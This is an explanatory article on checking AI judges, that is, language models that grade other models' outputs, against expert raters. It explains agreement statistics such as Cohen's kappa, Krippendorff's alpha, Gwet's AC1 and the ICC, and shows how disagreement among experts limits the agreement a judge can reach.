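# Agreement between AI judges and experts, measured against agreement among experts

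## How AI judges are checked against experts

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other AI systems. A developer gives it a user's question, a model's answer and instructions on what counts as good. The judge returns a score, a preference between two answers, or a yes or no on whether the answer meets a stated requirement. Researchers usually call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes its aim as approximating human preferences. In medicine, law and other specialised fields, the preferences that matter are those of experts, meaning people qualified in the field rather than crowdworkers or other lay raters.

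Developers check an AI judge against experts on a sample of cases and report how closely the two agree. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because experts also disagree with one another. Suppose a judge gives the same label as a doctor on 70% of cases. If two doctors working separately agree on 72%, the judge agrees with a doctor almost as often as a second doctor would. If the two doctors agree on 95%, the judge disagrees with a doctor six times as often as a second doctor would.

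### Why developers use judges

Expert time is expensive. Labelling by oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some tasks take several hours. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers make about 3,000 assessments of AI-written legal work. This took 242 hours, which the researchers valued at roughly $48,500, although many of the lawyers worked pro bono. Longer work takes more time to grade, and experts needed more than an hour on average for each comparison in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

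HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. A developer who wanted physicians to apply all the criteria would have to pay them to grade a new set of responses for every new model.

An AI judge can do a human rater's work for a few cents. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), clinicians took about ten minutes to evaluate each summary of patient records. The best AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary. Newer models can cost even less. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports 1.7 cents and two seconds per item for a judge running on GPT-6 Astra, compared with an estimated 60 cents for three lay raters.

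Experts remain affordable for small samples. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks, three experts scored 50 items for $221, or about $1.50 per item per expert. This makes validation practical, because experts label only a few dozen to a few thousand cases and the AI judge scores the rest.

### The validation procedure

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic wanted to monitor an AI assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. They collected 1,285 exchanges from 112 patients. Two physicians from a pool of three independently gave each exchange one of four labels, based on whether the assistant was meant to handle the question and whether it had handled it properly. When the two disagreed, they discussed the case and recorded a consensus, with the third physician joining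 if necessary.

The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the same exchanges. Its prompt set out the physicians' classification scheme as a series of decisions, with worked examples and approved clinical guidance. The team had refined this prompt on 132 simulated questions and did not change it once validation began. Adjusting it on the test cases would have partly fitted it to the answers.

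The AI judge agreed with the physicians' consensus on 1,196 of the 1,285 exchanges, or 93.1%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.852. In 50 of the 89 disagreements, the judge failed a reply that the physicians had accepted, half the time because it found the reply incomplete or too vague. The 93.1% should be compared with how often the two physicians agreed before they conferred, but Collaco and colleagues put that figure in a supplementary appendix. Readers of the main results alone therefore cannot tell which of the two imaginary clinics above this clinic resembles.

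Teams also use the procedure to pick a judge. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, three legal experts graded answers to at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law. The researchers compared three candidate models' scores with those grades and chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, whose scores followed the experts' most closely.

An AI judge that agrees well with human ratings on one task may agree poorly on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with 20 sets of human ratings, some by experts and some by lay people. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.84 on a set about following instructions to below zero, meaning less agreement than expected by chance, on ratings of conversational safety. Those models are now old, but this variation is why the researchers recommend validating a judge separately for each task.

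### Three rating tasks

Raters in these studies do one of three things, and each task tends to come with its own statistic.

The simplest judging task is to choose the better of two answers. In GDPval, experts saw a work request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. The usual statistic for this task is the match rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. OpenAI's automated grader matched the experts on 66% of comparisons, and the experts matched one another on 71%. Both figures should be compared with 50%, because a rater choosing at random between two answers would match a colleague half the time.

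Another task is to check an answer against written criteria. The rater marks each requirement, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, as met or not met. A plain match rate misleads here because the labels are lopsided. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench criteria as met in the data that OpenAI released for checking judges, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them on about 77% of labels. Studies therefore often report macro F1, which gives the two labels equal weight, or chance-corrected agreement, which is agreement beyond what the raters' overall label frequencies would produce by luck. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure, can be low when most criteria are met, even if raters seldom differ. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarising clinical evidence, therefore reports macro F1 and an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, alongside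 kappa.

The last task is to give a score. Croxford and colleagues used a form that covers nine qualities of a clinical summary, such as accuracy and organisation, nearly all on a five-point scale. Counting exact matches works poorly for scores because it treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Researchers instead use correlations, which measure whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, or coefficients that penalise large gaps more than small ones. Croxford and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, and their best judge reached 0.818. Bavaresco and colleagues used Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rank correlation for graded scores.

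Experts' performance also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues generated legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two documents preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When lawyers scored documents against criteria, the totals put a pair in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, and each evaluation took a median of 4.7 minutes instead of 1.9. The higher-level documents were also longer, and the researchers associate length with about two thirds of the preference advantage over chance. Still, comparing one judge's match rate from choosing between documents with another's from checking documents against criteria doesn't show which judge is better.

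### What the judge is compared with

When several experts have labelled the same items, a researcher has to decide which label the judge should match.

Using one expert's label per item takes the least expert time, but the label reflects that person's habits. Studies often resort to this for part of their data. For *iRULER* (2026), a tool that helps people revise their writing, two English tutors both scored 24 essays and divided another 72 between them, so most essays had a score from only one tutor.

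A researcher can also compare the judge with each expert in turn and average the results. *LexRubric* does this with its three legal experts and reports a match rate of 79.36% and a kappa of 0.589.

The remaining option is a pooled label, which combines several experts' ratings of an item into one. Croxford and colleagues took the median of seven raters' scores, others use the majority or the mean, and the Mayo Clinic physicians reached a consensus through discussion.

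How an AI judge compares with experts can depend heavily on which measure of expert agreement is used. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, measures two physicians' agreement using a version of F1. They scored 0.756 against each other, and 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated label, which was settled after their differences had been reviewed. A judge that scored 0.80 against the adjudicated label would look better than a physician by the first figure and worse by the other two. Neither comparison is fair, because the first figure measures the physicians against each other rather than against the label, and the other two are inflated by the physicians' own answers having gone into the label.

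To compare an AI judge with experts on equal terms, researchers can hold out one expert, pool the other experts' labels, and measure how closely the held-out expert agrees with the pool. This held-out expert baseline requires at least three experts, since holding out one of two would leave nothing to pool. For a matched comparison, researchers must score the judge against the same kind of label, on the same items, with the same statistic. They can also make a matched comparison without pooling. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, scored its judge, Gemma-4-31B, against each physician's label on 29,511 HealthBench cases, and scored each physician against the other physicians who had labelled the same case. The judge reached a macro F1 of 0.698 and the physicians 0.672.

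### Why experts disagree

Experts often disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites work in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline abnormalities. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed more about those in between.

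Some disagreement among experts comes from slips. Annotators interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) described fatigue and shortcuts such as judging a text's tone by its keywords. Other disagreements are trivial. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered 500 questions about patients' files, a task close to grading but not the same. The pairs agreed outright on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist then reviewed the rest and settled most of them. Of the settled cases, 39.2% were interchangeable answers, 36.4% were differences of no clinical importance, and 8.4% were clinically significant differences.

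Vague instructions also cause disagreement. Harvey and colleagues distinguish instructions that are too vague to determine the label from items that contain too little information for anyone to label. Rewriting the instructions fixes the first problem, while the second requires repairing or dropping the item. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a HealthBench conversation multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5. But this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and they could not link most of the rest to any feature.

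Experts may also belong to different schools of practice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Agreement was poor on all eight scales. On the scale for whether a reply kept within proper limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. Interviews showed that they differed because one wanted the system to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the other was content if it suggested professional help. Adding more raters would average out slips, but averaging these two psychiatrists' scores gives a 3, which neither believes is right. Three people are too few to show how common such splits are, and HealthBench suggests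 they are uncommon, since the identity of the physician accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in its labels.

Finally, some questions have no single right answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm, and reasonable raters who rank those aims differently will prefer different replies. However, Borgohain and Mariathas found that real medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds that physicians would disagree in their ratings. The grading criterion may still be clear in such cases. For example, physicians who disagree about a treatment may agree on whether a reply admitted the uncertainty.

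Disagreement among experts limits how well an AI judge can score. The limit is the highest agreement with the experts' recorded labels that any judge could reach, given how noisy those labels are. It differs from inter-expert agreement, which compares individuals who each have their own mistakes and biases. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than a typical expert can agree with each expert more closely than the experts agree with each other, as Gemma-4-31B did on HealthBench. Published terms for these quantities can be misleading. Bavaresco and colleagues use "upper bound" for the agreement between a single rater and the pooled label, but GPT-4o exceeded that bound on a set of generated recipes, scoring 0.78 against 0.65.

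## What match rates, chance-corrected statistics and correlations measure

With the same labels, an AI judge can score as high as the experts do on one statistic and zero on another. Suppose two experts mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. They both pass 85 and both fail 5. They disagree on the other 10, where each expert passes 5 that the other fails.

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails |
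|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Expert A fails | 5 | 5 |

The experts gave the same label to 90 of the 100 answers, so their match rate is 90%. Suppose a judge passes every answer without reading them. Each expert passed 90 answers, so the judge's match rate with each expert is also 90%, although it has shown no ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The match rate doesn't correct for chance agreement, and it counts every match equally, whichever label the raters agree on. In only five of their 90 matches did the experts agree that an answer failed, and a developer who wants a judge to catch bad answers cares mostly about those five.

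### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the match rate with the rate that chance would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed match rate, and Pe is the match rate expected if each rater kept their own overall pass rate but assigned labels at random. Two experts who each pass 90% of answers would then both pass an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Pe is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For the judge that passes everything, Pe is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90, which equals its match rate, so its kappa is 0.

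Kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreements, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) suggest in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. The experts disagreed on 10 answers, while chance would have produced 18 disagreements. The ratio is 0.56, so kappa is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

If both raters use two labels equally often, Pe is 0.5 and kappa is twice the match rate minus one. The correction then does not change the ranking of judges, but it makes the gap between judge and experts look larger on a task such as GDPval.

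Scott's pi, from 1955, has the same formula but a different idea of chance. It assumes that both raters share one pass rate, p, which is the average of their two actual rates:

Pe = p² + (1 − p)²

The two coefficients are equal for our experts because both passed 90% of the answers. They differ when one rater is more lenient. If expert A had passed all ten of the answers they split on, A would have passed 95 answers and expert B 85. The match rate would still be 90% and pi would still be 0.44, but Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.46. Cohen's formula uses each rater's own pass rate, so a difference in leniency lowers the agreement expected by chance. Pi treats that difference as disagreement, so the judge that passes everything has a pi of −0.05 but a Cohen's kappa of 0.

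### Panels of several experts

Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, to any number of raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that match:

share of matching pairs = Σ x(x − 1) / (J(J − 1))

J is the number of raters, x is the number who chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels. If two of three experts pass an answer and the third fails it, one of the three pairs of experts matches. Po is the average share of matching pairs across all items. Pe is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the panel's ratings. Kappa is then calculated from Po and Pe as before.

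Because Fleiss' kappa treats raters as interchangeable, it suits studies in which different experts label different items. It can also obscure the fact that one expert rates differently from the rest. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians matched on an average of 73% of traces, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.44. One obstetrician called 12 traces abnormal, while the others called between six and nine abnormal. Without that obstetrician, the match rate rose to 88% and kappa to 0.74. An AI judge with a kappa of 0.60 would therefore look better than the full panel but worse than the other four obstetricians.

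Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. With two labels and no missing data, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For our two experts, alpha is 0.447 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.444, and the difference comes from an adjustment for sample size. Alpha can handle missing ratings, and it lets the researcher choose how to measure the distance between two labels. Nominal alpha counts every mismatch equally, while ordinal and interval alpha count large gaps more than small ones.

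The choice of statistic can change the result a lot. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had people and several models rate AI-written summaries of employee survey comments on a three-point scale. Claude 2.1 matched the human ratings 79% of the time, with a nominal alpha of 0.42, an ordinal alpha of 0.60, a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 and a Spearman correlation of 0.62. Which model ranked best also depended on the statistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest kappa with the human ratings, at 0.44, but tied for the lowest match rate, at 76%. These gaps are small for a sample of 70 summaries, so the order could easily change with new data.

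The meaning of alpha also depends on whose ratings go into it. When it is calculated from one judge's repeated scores, it measures the judge's consistency, not its agreement with people. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score the same responses five times. The scores had an alpha of 0.908, but their correlation with human scores was only 0.666. When the researchers removed the written scoring criteria from the prompt, alpha was almost unchanged at 0.909, but the correlation fell to 0.591.

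### When one label dominates

Correcting for chance causes the opposite problem when one label is much more common than the others, because raters who nearly always match can get a low kappa. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990 in *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. In each case in the table below, two experts disagree on ten answers, five in each direction, and only the mix of labels on the answers they agree about changes.

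| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Match rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

Kappa can also fall when the raters are just as accurate. Suppose every answer is truly good or bad, and two experts each mislabel 5% of answers at random. Their expected match rate is 90.5% regardless of what share of the answers is good, but their kappa is about 0.81 if 50% are good, 0.61 if 90% are good and 0.25 if 98% are good. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) plots similar curves for pairs of equally accurate raters, and finds that this effect becomes noticeable once one label applies to more than about 60% of cases. The more common label in HealthBench exceeds that share.

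Statisticians disagree about whether it is a fault that kappa tends to be low when the cases are very similar. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) summarise the dispute in *Measuring agreement among several raters*. Kilem Gwet, a statistician, objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one of them at random. In practice, experts decide most cases deliberately. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population, whatever the measure. On their view, a low kappa is correct because the raters have not distinguished between the cases.

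Kraemer's reply is strong when the goal is to check a judge. The two experts in the last row of the table never agreed on a failure, so their labels give no evidence that either can recognise one. But a kappa near zero doesn't show that they are bad at the job, because the sample may contain too few bad answers to test them. A researcher could fix that by adding more.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports match rates alongside alpha because of this problem. Six models judged GPT-4o mini's replies on six criteria, including whether the reply was safe and whether it refused the request. The study compared each judge with itself across languages and with the other judges, but not with experts.

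Match rate and alpha can move in opposite directions, as the judges' verdicts on refusals show. For English requests about violence, crime and similar harms, the judges matched 95.47% of the time and alpha was 0.90. For requests involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, they matched 99.77% of the time, but alpha was only 0.40. GPT-4o mini refused almost none of these requests, so a few disagreements lowered alpha sharply.

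Reporting both statistics also helps to distinguish a low alpha caused by substantial disagreement from one caused by too little variation in the verdicts. One judge, Command A, gave the same verdict on refusals across six languages 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00 because there were hardly any refusals on which to test its consistency. When the six judges assessed whether the English replies about advice and decisions were safe, their match rate was 73.77% and alpha was −0.04. Here the judges disagreed substantially, since Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies unsafe while the others mostly accepted them.

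### Alternatives for lopsided labels

Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid the paradox. It keeps the kappa formula but replaces the chance term for two labels with

Pe = 2p(1 − p)

where p is again the average pass rate. The underlying model is that raters label easy cases correctly and guess only on hard ones. As one label becomes more common, this version of Pe shrinks, so AC1 stays close to the match rate. For our two experts, Pe is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88.

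Real ratings can look much like this example. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compares the two coefficients on psychiatric interviews. For one set of diagnoses, the match rate was 89%, kappa was 0.441 and AC1 was 0.870.

However, AC1 also gives a high score to the judge that passes everything. Its AC1 with either expert is 0.89, slightly above the 0.88 between the experts. AC1 is based on a model in which raters recognise easy failures and guess evenly on hard cases, which doesn't fit a judge that never gives a failing label. A more general objection concerns AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p). Vanbelle and colleagues explain that this is the *dis*agreement expected by chance under Scott's model, and critics consider it misleading to subtract it from observed agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for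 Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) accepts the guessing model as more realistic than Cohen's, but finds that Gwet's formula gives a biased estimate under that model. A study that reports only AC1 could therefore fail to detect that a judge has no skill, which is a good reason to report kappa and macro F1 as well, as EvidenceAgentBench does.

Macro F1 measures agreement on each label separately and averages the results. For one label, the formula is

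F1 = 2 × items that both raters gave the label / (items rater A gave it + items rater B gave it)

Our experts have an F1 of 170 / 180, or 0.94, on passes and 10 / 20, or 0.50, on failures. Their macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.72. The judge that passes everything has an F1 of 0.95 on passes and 0 on failures, so its macro F1 is 0.47. Swapping the raters doesn't change F1, so researchers can use it to compare two experts without deciding that one of them is right.

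Macro F1 doesn't correct for chance. With two labels, a rater who guessed at random but passed the same share of answers as the expert would score about 0.5, so the baseline for the macro F1 scores of the MeditronFO judge and the physicians is 0.5 rather than zero. Because the two labels count equally, half of the score in our example depends on the ten answers that each expert failed.

The following table gives all these statistics for the 100 answers. It includes the Pearson correlation, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0.

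| Statistic | The two experts | Judge that passes everything, with either expert |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0 |
| Scott's pi, and Fleiss' kappa for two raters | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.44 | undefined |

The correlation is undefined for the judge because its labels never vary.

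### Correlations and agreement on scores

For scores, Pearson's correlation compares how far each pair lies from the two raters' own averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two raters' scores for an item, and x̄ and ȳ are their average scores. The formula subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's spread, so constant differences in leniency and differences in how widely the scores range don't affect the correlation. Suppose an expert gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, the highest possible value, but the judge never gives the same score as the expert.

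Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If the judge scored the four answers 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a ten-point scale, Spearman's correlation would still be 1, while Pearson's would fall to 0.89.

A constant shift doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which of several models is best, as long as the judge is equally lenient with all of them. It does matter when the scores have a fixed meaning. If the pass mark is 4, the expert who scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 would pass one answer, and the judge who scored everything a point higher would pass two.

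Weighted kappa takes account of both the shift and the size of each disagreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the gap between the two scores. The judge is always one point away from the expert, so the average penalty is 1. Pairing their scores at random would give an average of 1.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1 / 1.5, or 0.33. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap. The average penalty is still 1, but random pairing would give 3.5, so weighted kappa rises to 0.71. Readers need to know which weights a study used before comparing its weighted kappa with another result.

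The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the item, the leniency of the rater and leftover error. It estimates reliability, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that would recur if comparable raters scored the same items again. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version that measures absolute agreement. They prefer it to Pearson's correlation because the latter ignores differences in calibration. For a single rater, the formula is

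ICC = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1)MSE + (k / n)(MSR − MSE))

There are n items and k raters. MSI, MSR and MSE are the mean squares for items, raters and error, which measure how much of the variation in the scores comes from each source. For the shifted judge, MSI is 3.33, MSR is 2 and MSE is 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / 4.33, or 0.77. Another version of the ICC measures consistency and leaves out differences between raters' averages, so it would give this judge a perfect score of 1.

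| Statistic | Expert scores 1, 2, 3, 4; judge scores 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|
| Match rate | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 |

The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If the expert scored the four answers 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the judge was again one point higher each time, the ICC would drop from 0.77 to 0.40. The judge's error is the same size, but it is now large compared with the differences between answers. Kappa has a similar problem when labels are lopsided. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that, for pass-or-fail labels and reasonably large samples, Cohen's kappa is very close to an ICC.

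Li and colleagues also report the normalised mean absolute error, which measures the size of the error directly. It is the average gap divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge that is always one point too high has an error of 0.25 in both examples.

A study should also state whether its ICC describes one rater or an average of several, because averaging cancels out some individual error. If single raters have an ICC of 0.50, the average of 12 raters has an ICC of 0.92. A reader who compares an AI judge with the 0.92 figure is comparing it with a panel rather than with one expert.

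### Verbal labels for kappa

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Negative values are "poor" agreement, 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to Moons and Vandervieren, the scale has more than 92,000 citations, but its cut-offs are based on Landis and Koch's personal experience with Cohen's kappa rather than on evidence. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (2020), but still recommended them as a useful guide.

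Researchers now apply the same words to other statistics, which can give the same ratings conflicting labels. Our two experts have "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. A review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025), calls the scale inappropriate for AC1 because the two coefficients aren't comparable.

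The verbal labels also don't show sampling error. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval around the experts' kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". In an example from Moons and Vandervieren, three teachers marked six students' answers to a mathematics question. Their version of kappa was 0.69, which is "substantial" on the scale. After repeatedly resampling the six students, the researchers could be 95% confident only that agreement was at least "fair".

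Even with better estimates, the scale would not account for how well experts agree on the same items, which is its main weakness for validating judges. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.50 with each of two experts, which counts as "moderate" on any set of answers. That is slightly better than the experts' agreement with each other on our 100 mostly good answers (0.44), but much worse than their agreement on the balanced set (0.80).

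## How expert disagreement limits the agreement a judge can reach

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts give the same pass-or-fail label to 75% of answers. If they make their mistakes independently, a perfect judge would match each of them on about 85% of the answers. Researchers have often treated inter-expert agreement as the highest score a machine could reach, which would put the limit in this example at 75%.

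### Pass-or-fail labels

Suppose that every answer is truly good or truly bad, and that each expert labels it correctly with probability p. Their mistakes are independent, so an answer that one expert gets wrong is no more likely than any other to mislead the second. With only two labels, the experts match when both are right and also when both are wrong:

match rate between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

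A perfect judge always gives the true label, so it matches an expert whenever the expert is right:

match rate between a perfect judge and one expert = p

Solving the first equation gives p in terms of the experts' match rate, A:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions and make errors independently at the same rate. If they agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time, so a judge's agreement with either expert has a ceiling of about 85%. The ceiling is higher than the experts' agreement with each other because a perfect judge disagrees with an expert only when that expert is wrong, while two experts disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

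The model also converts a judge's match rate into an estimate of its accuracy. A judge that is right with probability q, and whose mistakes are independent of the experts', matches an expert at this rate:

match rate between judge and expert = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When the experts agree with each other 75% of the time, a judge that agrees with an expert 75% of the time is right on 85% of answers, the same as a single expert. A judge that agrees with an expert 80% of the time is right on 92% of answers.

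*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, provides real figures for this calculation. Six human annotators labelled 90 model responses, with two annotators per response. The two annotators agreed on 88.9% of responses, and the AI judge agreed with 86.7% of the 180 human labels. Under the model, an annotator was right 94% of the time and the judge 92%. The two agreement rates differ by only four labels out of 180, which could easily be due to chance.

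If passes and failures are equally common, experts who agree 75% of the time have a kappa of 0.50. A perfect judge would then have a kappa of 0.71, the square root of 0.50, with either expert. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between a judge and an expert on one kind of label, and 0.54 between that expert and a second expert on a subset of the same responses. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the fine distinctions between labels rather than in the judge. The judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did. But a better judge could still score much higher, because the square-root rule, which is only approximate for these labels, puts the ceiling near 0.73.

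Independence is a strong assumption, and *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a limit without it. The limit requires only that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on items that another annotator gets right. For a large panel, the annotators' average accuracy then cannot exceed the square root of their average match rate. With a match rate of 75%, that limit is 87%, only slightly above the 85% from the simpler model.

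### Labels pooled from several experts

Pooling removes some of the experts' mistakes, which raises the ceiling. The majority label of three experts is right when at least two of them are right:

accuracy of the majority label = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each expert is right with probability p = 0.854, the majority of three experts is right 94% of the time, so a perfect judge matches it on 94% of answers. A fourth expert who did not vote matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 81% of answers.

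| Comparison | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Two experts with each other | 75.0% |
| A fourth expert with the majority of three | 81.3% |
| A perfect judge with one expert | 85.4% |
| One of the three experts with a majority that includes their own vote | 87.5% |
| A perfect judge with the majority of three | 94.2% |

Suppose a study compares how often a judge matches the majority label of three experts with how often the experts match each other. A judge exactly as accurate as one expert would score 81%, against 75% for the experts, and would appear six points better. If the study instead measured how often each expert matches the majority label, which that expert's own vote helped to decide, the same judge would appear six points worse. With a majority of five experts, the judge's advantage in the first comparison grows to almost nine points.

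*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the held-out expert baseline. A small mismatch remains, because the held-out expert is compared with one fewer expert than the judge is.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) still makes the unmatched comparison between a judge's agreement with pooled expert labels and the agreement between individual experts. It checks three judges against the pooled labels of five experts. The judge that assesses whether a model has merely recalled a law from memory had a kappa of 0.77 with the pooled labels. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.62 to 0.88, and the paper concludes that the judge's agreement is comparable to theirs. Pooling probably inflated the 0.77, but the paper also compares the judges with each expert separately. This comparison is fairer, and its kappas of 0.66 to 0.88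 support much the same conclusion.

### Scores

Random errors also lower correlations. They make scores more spread out without making two sets of scores rise and fall together any more closely, as Udny Yule shows with a short proof in the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

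To apply it to a judge, treat each expert's score as the item's true score plus a random error. The true score is the average that a very large group of comparable experts would give. A single expert's reliability, R₁, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

R₁ = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Two experts' scores have only the true scores in common, so the correlation between them is R₁, the reliability of a single expert. A perfect judge gives the true scores, so its reliability is 1. By Spearman's formula, its correlation with one expert is √R₁, which is higher than R₁ whenever R₁ is between 0 and 1.

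Averaging the scores of k experts leaves the true scores unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

The highest correlation a judge's scores can have with the experts' average is √Rₖ. Another expert's scores, which contain the usual amount of error, would correlate with that average at √(R₁ × Rₖ). The table gives both values when R₁ is 0.5.

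| Experts in the average | Reliability | Another expert's correlation with it | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

A judge that correlates at 0.61 with the average of three experts is therefore about as good as one expert, even though two experts correlate at only 0.50 with each other. A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. Single raters had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55 in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which compared AI judges with people on interpretations of qualitative research data.

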